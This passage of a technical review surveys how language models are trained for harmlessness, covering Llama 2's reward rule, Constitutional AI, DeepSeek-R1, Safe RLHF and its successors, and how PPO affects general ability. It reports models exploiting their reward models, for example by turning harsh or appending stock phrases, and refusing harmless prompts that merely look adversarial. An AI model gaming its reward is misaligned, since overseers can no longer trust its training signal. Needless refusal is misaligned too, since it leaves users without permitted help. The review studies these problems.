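| Wifi (tagged) | refuses | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | +2.9 |
| Recipe (untagged) | gives recipe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | +1.7 |
| Recipe (untagged) | refuses | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.4 |

PPO would train the policy to refuse the first request and answer the second. The helpfulness score doesn't affect the reward for a tagged prompt, so a curt refusal gets the same reward as a considerate one unless the safety model scores the considerate one higher.

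The rule can also go wrong on a harmless prompt. Suppose the word "Crack" leads the safety model to give the recipe a score of 0.10. That is below the threshold, so the recipe's converted score becomes −2.2. The refusal still passes the safety check and keeps its −1.4, which is now the higher score, so PPO would teach the policy to refuse. Touvron and colleagues used the Christmas Crack request as an example of a harmless prompt that looks adversarial, and found that Llama 2's chat model sometimes had trouble with such prompts.

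On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. The threshold therefore works as a backup to the tags. If a harmful prompt has no tag, nearly half of the unsafe answers to it could score above the threshold and earn a reward for helpfulness.

PPO training used the same batch size, group size and clip range as InstructGPT. β was 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for the larger ones. Training lasted 200 to 400 rounds. Each round took about 330 seconds for the model with 70 billion parameters, so a full run would take roughly 18 to 37 hours.

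Llama 2's chat model first learned from a few thousand written examples of safe answers. The early rounds of RLHF used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and then trains on the one with the highest reward. After the fourth version, Touvron and colleagues also ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling produced. They generated safer answers by putting a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before the prompt, and then trained the model to give those answers without the line.

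In one example, the model was asked to write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars. An early supervised version wrote the email in the voice of a robbed traveller. The fifth RLHF version, trained with PPO, refused and explained why. The example cannot show how much PPO contributed, because many other steps separate the two versions.

### AI feedback guided by written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgments about harm with those of a language model. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but for harm they supplied only 16 short principles. Under one of these, the model chooses the answer that is less harmful and closer to what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.

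The method begins with a supervised stage. In the paper's example, a model trained only to be helpful answers the wifi request by recommending an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then prompt it to criticise its answer and rewrite it. The new answer describes the hacking as an invasion of privacy, advises against it and warns of legal trouble. They repeated this four times for each of 182,831 harmful prompts, with a randomly chosen principle each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. To keep the fine-tuned model helpful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to about 135,000 ordinary prompts.

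Reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model. This model already declines many harmful requests, so PPO has good refusals to reinforce from the first round. According to Bai and colleagues, the supervised stage is mainly meant to provide these early refusals and to shorten the reinforcement learning.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the wifi request. A separate feedback model receives a principle and the two answers as options A and B, and the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the label. Suppose it gives 0.8 to the answer that explains the objection and 0.2 to the one with instructions. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two reward scores match this label when they differ by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A human choice would count as 1 and 0, so training would keep pushing the scores further apart.

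Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When they let the feedback model reason in writing before it chose, it usually gave one option a probability close to 1. They therefore limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which corresponds to a difference in scores of at most 0.4. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

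For a harmless request, such as one for a recipe, crowdworkers still choose the more helpful answer, as in the older method. The researchers combined about 135,000 of these human comparisons with 182,831 machine-generated comparisons about harm and trained a single reward model on all of them. They then ran PPO with the same settings as in Anthropic's earlier work.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm, and the new models were almost never evasive. Part of the difference probably arose because the human labels came from a time when workers tended to reward evasive answers, while the workers who judged the final models had instructions to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the whole training method works than that AI judges harm better than people do.

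The policy could still exploit the reward. When trained for too long, it became overly harsh or ended its replies to harmful prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. This kind of correction takes much less work than it would with human labels, because a developer can change a sentence and have the feedback model label the comparisons again.

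### What developers use now

DeepSeek uses GRPO to train for safety as well as reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model whose last stage of reinforcement learning combined rewards for correct mathematics and code with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The safety reward came from a separate model. That model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe", so it scores each answer individually instead of comparing pairs.

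Every general prompt belongs to either the safety set or the helpfulness set and gets the matching reward. The wifi request would get only a safety score and the recipe only a helpfulness score, with no threshold like Llama 2's to override the helpfulness score. The helpfulness model reads only the final answer, but the safety model also reads the written reasoning. A policy that worked out how to break into the network and then refused could therefore still get a low safety score.

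Guo and colleagues used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against a reward model could teach the policy to exploit it. They rated the finished model's safety as moderate on its own, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with a separate risk-control system.

The main reasons for choosing GRPO over PPO were memory and compute, since GRPO needs no value model. InstructGPT had limited both by using a small value model, but predicting the final reward becomes harder as answers get longer. A reasoning model may write a page, notice a mistake and start again, so the first half of an answer is a poor guide to its reward.

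PPO also needed more tuning. In a test on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ was at its common default of 0.95, but came close when λ was 1.0. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) explains why the default can fail on long answers. The reward arrives at the end, and its influence shrinks by a factor of λ for every token further back. At 0.95, a token 20 places before the end gets about 36% of the signal, and a token 100 places before the end gets less than 1%. Short refusals should therefore be affected much less than long chains of reasoning.

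The name of the algorithm says little about how tightly it holds a model in place. The settings for DeepSeek-R1 come from its first stage of reinforcement learning, and the later stage kept most of them:

| Setting | InstructGPT | Llama 2 chat | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO | GRPO |
| Clip setting ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.02 | 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Answers per round | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
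| Gradient steps per round | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Reference model during the run | fixed | fixed | replaced every 400 steps |

The values of β are not directly comparable, because the rewards have different scales and GRPO puts the penalty in the loss. The clip settings are easier to compare. With ε at 10, the allowed range for the ratio is −9 to 11. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to raise a token's probability only after it has grown elevenfold, and it never removes the incentive to lower it, because the ratio cannot be negative. Guo and colleagues reported that a lower ε blocked the updates of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable. They replaced the reference model with the latest policy because they expected a long run to move the policy far from its starting point. A penalty against a moving reference does not limit how far the policy moves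 from that starting point, so results on how well PPO preserves abilities may not carry over to models trained this way.

Without a value model, GRPO gives a whole answer a single score. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a review of training methods for language models, lists this as a weakness. For example, if a long and mostly useful chemistry answer contained one dangerous sentence, GRPO would lower the probability of every token in the answer, including those in the harmless explanation.

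For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta replaced PPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs instead of generating and scoring new answers during training. Meta reported that DPO needed less computing power than PPO for large models and produced models that followed instructions better. The preference data included adversarial prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them, so DPO did part of the safety training that PPO had done for Llama 2.

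Some researchers working on reasoning still use PPO and have repaired its value model instead of removing it. One method, VC-PPO, trains the value model on a fixed policy before reinforcement learning begins, because a value model copied from the reward model gives biased predictions at first. It also uses separate values of λ for the value model and the policy. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added seven techniques to PPO and trained a model with 32 billion parameters. It scored higher on a mathematics competition than models trained with GRPO or a related method, DAPO. This suggests that PPO's weakness on long answers can be fixed, but the experiment had no safety objective.

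DeepSeek has since reduced the role of reinforcement learning in producing its final model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trains specialist models with GRPO, for fields such as mathematics and coding. It then merges more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. The final model writes answers, and training reduces

Σ w × KL(final model ‖ specialist)

where w is the weight of each specialist. Here the KL divergence pulls the model towards its teachers instead of holding it near its starting point. DeepSeek has also dropped reward models that return a single learned number. For tasks without a checkable answer, the policy itself judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers.

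A teacher model specialised in safety could pass on its refusals this way. But the post-training section of *DeepSeek-V4* describes no safety training, so outsiders cannot tell whether there was such a teacher, what reward was used to train it or how much weight it had. By contrast, Llama 2's developers disclosed the reward rule, the threshold and its error rates, and the settings of the PPO run.

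## Can harmlessness be a constraint instead of part of the reward?

PPO needs a single number for each answer, so developers must decide how much weight to give helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic set these weights through its mix of comparisons and prompts, and Meta set them through Llama 2's rule for switching between two scores. A developer could instead choose a limit on harm and let the software adjust the weights until the model meets the limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this by combining PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Researchers call the combination PPO-Lagrangian, and the resulting models are named Beaver.

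### Separate judgments of help and harm

Annotators first label each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. The annotators then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they never have to decide which matters more. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organised. The annotator marks the complete answer as more helpful and the refusal as less harmful.

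Judging helpfulness and safety separately made the labels somewhat more consistent. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier dataset by many of the same researchers. The later PKU-SafeRLHF dataset extended the list of harms.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. A limit on cost needs a meaningful zero, which rankings alone do not supply, so Dai and colleagues added a term for each answer's safety label:

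extra loss = log(1 + exp(−C)) for an unsafe answer

extra loss = log(1 + exp(C)) for a safe answer

where C is the cost. An unsafe answer adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2 and 2.13 if its cost is −2, so training pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. On test data, the first round's cost model put 95.6% of answers on the correct side of zero. The models for the next two rounds managed about 85%.

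### How the multiplier moves

The aim is to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a chosen limit. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the method combines the two in a Lagrangian:

L = average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

PPO changes the policy to raise L, and a separate update changes λ to lower it. The multiplier λ acts as a price on harm. At λ = 2, one extra unit of cost cancels two units of reward. If the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and the update raises λ. If the average cost is below the limit, the update lowers λ. The rule is

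log(new λ) = log(λ) + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

where α sets the speed of adjustment and the logarithm keeps λ positive. The software estimates the average cost from recent answers.

For each token, the method estimates one advantage from the reward and another from the cost, then combines them:

A = (A_reward − λ × A_cost) / (1 + λ)

Suppose a token in a set of wifi-hacking instructions has a reward advantage of 1.3 and a cost advantage of 1. In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. With those settings and invented average costs, three updates go as follows:

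| Update | Average cost | Cost minus limit | λ before | λ after | Token's combined advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.22 | +0.04 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.35 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | 1.35 | 1.21 | +0.04 |

Before the first update, the combined advantage is +0.15, so PPO makes the instructions more probable. After two updates, the penalty for harm is high enough that PPO makes them less probable. At the third update, the average harm score is within the limit, so the penalty falls and PPO makes the instructions more probable again.

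Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing as λ rises. The software subtracts half of the KL penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost. After the division, the combined advantage includes half the nominal penalty, whatever the value of λ. The paper's β of 0.1 therefore restrains the policy like a β of 0.05 applied to the combined score.

### The Beaver experiments

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with supervised training on 52,000 instruction examples. They trained it in three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the current model generated answers, annotators judged them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before running PPO. Before the second and third rounds, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. For example, Beaver-v1 declined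 to answer a question about the ideal murder weapon, but then discussed suitable knives and guns.

The researchers built an evaluation set from prompts written for the 14 categories, public prompts kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from their searches. Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo rating was 363.86 points above Alpaca's for helpfulness and 237.98 points above it for harmlessness. Under the standard Elo formula, which turns wins and losses into a rating, these gaps mean Beaver-v3 would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, the gaps were 244.91 and 268.31 points.

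These figures combine the effects of new data, three rounds of training and the constraint. To isolate the constraint, the researchers also trained models on a fixed combination of the two scores:

score = reward − ν × cost

The Safe RLHF paper tested seven values of ν, the weight on harmlessness: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca's. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

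This supports the adjustable multiplier, though less strongly than it may seem. For any fixed λ, the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference model reweighted by exp((reward − λ × cost) / β), which is the earlier formula with a different reward. A fixed weight equal to the final λ, with the same KL strength, would therefore have the same best policy. The advantage of adjusting λ must come from finding a good value without a search, or from the path that training takes. Seven runs, with nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

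The experiments also don't show whether safety training reduced general ability. Judges rated helpfulness by comparing answers, largely to sensitive prompts, and a model can improve at those while getting worse at algebra. The main results include no standard ability benchmark such as MMLU. Every PPO step included supervised training on the Alpaca examples as a substitute for pretraining text that the researchers could not obtain. If Beaver did keep its abilities, that extra training may be the reason. Alpaca was also a small model with little tuning, so it had much to gain from any training on human preferences and less ability to lose than a well-tuned chat model.

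The procedure also takes a lot of labor and compute. It used 70 trained annotators and three cycles of labeling and reinforcement learning, and it needs a cost model and a way to predict future cost on top of PPO's usual networks. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) reports harmlessness comparable to Beaver's from a single supervised run on 30,000 examples.

### What an average can hide

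A limit on average cost permits harmful answers as long as safe ones offset them. Suppose a reference model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, compliance has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, β is 1, and the limit is 0. The average cost reaches the limit when λ is about 1.6, where the best policy still complies half of the time. A limit of −0.8 would reduce compliance to 10%, with λ at about 2.7. A stricter limit on the average, such as the −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their last two rounds, allows less harm but doesn't rule it out.

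The offsetting can also happen between prompts. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers one prompt too cautiously, at a cost of −10, and another unsafely, at a cost of 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero despite the unsafe answer.

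They tested this with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. More training with the average constraint did not make it safer, but their method, RePO, reduced the number of unsafe answers. RePO replaces each cost with max(cost, 0), so a safe answer counts as zero and cannot offset an unsafe one. When the cost model rates an answer as safe, PPO trains only for helpfulness. Otherwise it subtracts λ times the cost advantage, and λ can rise up to a cap but never fall.

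| Starting model | Further training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

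The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF illustrates the problem. Its average cost was far below zero, yet the cost model rated 23% of its answers as unsafe. RePO improved safety and also raised the average helpfulness score, by 1.01 for Alpaca and 0.16 for Llama, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71 and 1.20. The Beaver reward and cost models supplied both the training signal and these scores, so the scores are probably inflated. GPT-4 judged answers to a largely different set of prompts and rated far fewer of them as safe, but it ranked the methods in the same order. RePO still needs separate value models for reward and cost, so it saves no computation compared with Safe RLHF.

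### A test before release

A measured average has another weakness, because it comes from a sample. The sampled answers may meet the limit when the true average does not. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training they add a safety margin to the measured cost, which grows with the variation between answers. They then test the finished model on prompts that they held back, and calculate

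upper bound = average cost + t × s / √m

where m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

Suppose the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 8, the limit is 0 and the developer accepts a 10% risk of error, which makes t about 1.28. With 400 test answers, the bound is 0.01 and the model narrowly fails. With 4,000 answers, the bound is −0.34 and the same model passes. The guarantee therefore requires data that the developer cannot use for training, and the developer may still end up with no model to release.

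In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted error rate of 10%, every model passed the test and met the limit on a large separate dataset. A method that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of 30 successes in a row. The researchers also compared single runs of a 3-billion-parameter model at five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. On 100 other prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers to Safe RLHF's by 55 to 30 for helpfulness and by 46 to 29 for harmlessness.

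The guarantee covers only the average cost measured by the cost model, so safety compensation can still occur. It also holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and they won't if people invent new ways to disguise harmful requests. HC-RLHF replaces PPO with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that needs no value model, so its results are only indirect evidence about PPO.

### A fixed penalty

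Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, kept PPO but removed the updates to λ. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

with λ fixed throughout. The penalty applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough λ keeps the excess small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 10. The best policy that obeys the limit pays no penalty, so a policy that breaks the limit can score higher overall only if its extra reward, at most 10, exceeds its penalty. With λ at 100, the average cost of the optimal policy can therefore exceed the limit by at most 0.1. In practice Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment, which gives up much of this guarantee and brings back a search that Safe RLHF had avoided.

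CS-RLHF's formula resembles RePO's, but it takes the maximum after averaging the costs instead of before. With costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of 0, CS-RLHF averages them to −2.5 and applies no penalty. RePO first turns the costs into 0 and 5, then penalises their average of 2.5. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint holds only in expectation, not for each answer.

They also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe. They argue that ranking two safe answers forces one of them to have the higher cost, and that many such comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero. They also found that Beaver's cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it rated a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical as unsafe. On 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, Beaver's cost model marked 94 as safe and the new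 classifier marked 786. Human experts confirmed that 714 of those 786 were safe.

That gap is hard to reconcile with the roughly 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured for a cost model trained on data from all three rounds. Different prompts or a different cut-off between safe and unsafe may explain part of the discrepancy. It matters beyond Safe RLHF because researchers still use the Beaver models as judges, for example in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026).

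On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF by 602 to 503 for helpfulness and by 677 to 455 for harmlessness, with the rest tied. On 120 disguised harmful requests, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but these were judged by CS-RLHF's own cost model. CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison cannot show that a fixed penalty works better than an adjustable λ. Under the new labels, any information that could be used maliciously also counts as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, which could increase over-refusal.

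### Limiting the worst answers

A 2026 successor, RAD, constrains the whole spread of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort the costs of the policy's answers and those of the reference model's answers from lowest to highest, and then compare them rank by rank. The training constraint requires

average of max(reference cost − policy cost, 0) ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement, 10 in their experiments. Ideally the policy has a lower cost at every rank, which would rule out getting worse at the harmful end. But the constraint counts only improvements. Suppose the reference model's costs are −9, −3, 3 and 9, and the policy's are −49, −3, 3 and 12. The first rank improves by 40, so the average improvement is 10 and the policy passes, although its worst answer has become more harmful. The paper's safety guarantee assumes that such reversals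 disappear during training.

Developers can avoid most of this problem by giving more weight to the answers the cost model rates most harmful. One version of RAD counts only the worst tenth. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model rated 97% of that version's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for RAD with equal weights. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, GPT-4o mini preferred the worst-tenth version in 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and preferred Safe RLHF in 24.9%. That difference is small compared with the variation between the three training runs. The reward model also rated the worst-tenth version as less helpful than Safe RLHF. Because RAD uses REINFORCE without a value model, it needed two graphics processors, while Safe RLHF needed four.

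Another proposal does not change the model's parameters. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generate several answers to each request and return the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. They set λ in advance, using answers to a small set of prompts. For the ideal policy, average cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple search finds the λ that meets the cost limit. In the earlier example of a model that complies 90% of the time, λ would be about 1.6.

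This approach cannot erase knowledge, because training never changes the model's parameters, though the scoring can still select a refusal over a useful answer. It performed best among the tested methods that steer a frozen model, and it came close to methods that change the parameters. It still limits average cost, so it retains the weakness of that limit. It also moves computation from training to use, because the system must generate and score several answers for each question.

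## Does general ability fall after training with PPO?

The published measurements disagree. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT models lost a good deal of reading and translation ability, while Anthropic's large models held steady or improved on most tests. Open models since 2024 have changed little outside the skills their rewards targeted. Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of PPO, and even fewer isolate the effect of safety training, so each model's training objective and starting point matter as much as its scores.

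### InstructGPT's losses

Ouyang and colleagues ran the same benchmarks on GPT-3, a supervised model and a model trained with plain PPO, without the pretraining text that the main InstructGPT models also used. The plain PPO model showed especially clear losses on three tests: SQuADv2, DROP and French-to-English translation. In SQuADv2, the model answers questions about a paragraph and should reply "Not in background" when the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. DROP questions require some reasoning about a passage, such as working out which of several age groups is the second largest.

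The scores below are for the models with 175 billion parameters. The prompts were "few-shot", meaning they included several worked examples before the question. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 |
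| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 |
| SST (positive or negative review) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 |

On SQuADv2, the PPO model scored 17.8 points below GPT-3, while the supervised model scored only 3.9 points below it. On DROP and QuAC, the supervised model scored slightly higher than GPT-3, so the PPO model's entire loss on those two benchmarks came after supervised training.

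These subtractions give only a rough estimate of PPO's effect, because the PPO runs didn't start from the supervised model in the table. That model was trained for 16 passes over the human-written answers. The PPO runs started from one trained for only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. If that starting model had lost less ability than the one in the table, the subtractions underestimate the loss from PPO.

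PPO also improved scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, GPT-3 answered truthfully 28.4% of the time, the supervised model 51.5% and the PPO model 75.5%. A model can score well on truth by saying nothing useful, so Ouyang and colleagues also counted the answers that were both true and informative. By that measure, GPT-3 scored 25.1%, the supervised model 27.1% and the PPO model 75.2%, so nearly all of the improvement came with PPO. When the prompt also told the PPO model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 94.4% of its answers were true, but only 58.8% were both true and informative.

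Customers probably would not have noticed the losses. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons on customers' prompts, and the added pretraining text made little difference to their preferences. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The labelers had put helpfulness first during training, so the lost points should not be attributed to training for safety. Toxicity barely changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automatic rater gave GPT-3's continuations an average of 0.231 and the PPO model's 0.228 when the prompt contained no special instruction. When the prompt asked for respectful text, GPT-3 scored 0.233 and the PPO model 0.205. The experiment therefore shows that PPO can reduce a model's general ability, but it rewarded the model for pleasing labelers on ordinary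 requests. A reward for refusing dangerous requests might reduce ability by a larger or smaller amount.

### Anthropic's results by model size

Bai and colleagues did use a reward for harmlessness when they trained Anthropic's assistant models, also in 2022. They applied PPO to models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and compared each with the raw pretrained model by average accuracy on seven tests: MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, TriviaQA and three sets of science questions.

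Bai and colleagues found that, with no worked examples in the prompt, small models did worse after PPO, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. They called the small models' losses "severe" alignment taxes and the large models' gains alignment bonuses. With worked examples, the two large models scored about the same as before PPO. Askell and colleagues had earlier seen a similar difference between small and large models on coding, using much milder interventions.

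The bonus probably reflects better use of existing knowledge. The large models' advantage disappeared when the versions with and without PPO both saw worked examples, but it should have survived if PPO had taught new facts or skills. This suggests that PPO mainly taught the models to recognise a question and answer it.

The small models' losses may be partly due to the experiment's design. Almost all of the human comparisons involved text written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on little of the weaker text that small models write. Training was also less stable for small models. The prompts also listed the options for multiple-choice questions, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones, and may have exaggerated the difference between them.

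Bai and colleagues also tested programming, which the human feedback hardly covered. They took models already trained on Python code and gave them the same PPO training on ordinary conversation. Small models became worse at writing Python functions, while large ones became modestly better. Without PPO, the 52-billion-parameter model did slightly better still when its prompt included a couple of code examples. When the prompt contained buggy code, PPO gave no advantage.

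These results are better evidence about safety training than InstructGPT's, because the models learned to refuse harmful requests. A large model kept its average test scores after this training, with a KL penalty too weak to matter much. But the reward combined helpfulness and harmlessness, so a gain in test scores from one could have hidden a loss from the other.

### GPT-4's exams and calibration

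OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the pretrained GPT-4 with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Unlike InstructGPT's training, GPT-4's included explicit safety rewards. A separate classifier used a written rubric to classify each answer, and the model was rewarded for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. OpenAI withheld further details of the training method, so the comparison is evidence about the effect of RLHF, which probably used PPO.

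The steady average conceals large changes on single exams. Scores rose on 13 and fell on 15:

| Exam | Questions | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| Medical self-assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Advanced Sommelier | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% |

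Many of the swings are probably due to chance. The drop in microeconomics amounts to four questions, and the rise on the mathematics contest to three. The 3.2-point fall on the medical exam is harder to attribute to chance because it means about 35 more wrong answers. Scores on all three sommelier exams, which have 979 questions in total, rose by two or three points. These figures are compatible with a small but real loss in some subjects and a real gain in others.

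OpenAI did not make the same comparison for essays and other written answers. Its procedure for those probably favoured a model that follows instructions, so the pretrained model would have been at a disadvantage.

RLHF damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives its chosen answers 80% probability, about 80% of them are right. On a subset of MMLU, the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated, but it was much less so after RLHF.

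The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty suggests one possible cause of overconfidence. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2, and A is right on 80% of such questions. If the reward model scores A one point higher and the KL coefficient β is 0.5, the odds of A rise from 4 to 4 × exp(1 / 0.5), or about 30. The policy now picks A with a probability of 97%, although A is still right only 80% of the time. Accuracy hasn't changed, so exam scores would stay the same, but anyone who uses the probabilities to decide when to check an answer would be misled.

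A model can be less well calibrated than its pretrained version and still be well calibrated by other standards. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on questions from the United States medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence.

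### Open models, stage by stage

Developers have changed both their data and their algorithms since InstructGPT and the first GPT-4. For later models, the most useful evidence comes from open projects that publish scores after each stage of training. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO. In the PPO stage, a program rather than a learned reward model scored the answers to mathematics problems and to instructions with a testable condition, such as a set number of paragraphs. It gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

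| Test | 8B: SFT | 8B: DPO | 8B: PPO | 405B: SFT | 405B: DPO | 405B: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
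| HumanEval (Python) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

The PPO stage raised the scores that it targeted and changed most of the others by no more than about a point. For a third model, with 70 billion parameters, no score moved by more than 0.7 points. These results may understate how much ability PPO training can remove, because Lambert and colleagues saved the model every 40 to 100 steps and kept the version that did best on their development tests, which include those in the table. Runs in which the model drifted further from its starting point usually had lower average scores.

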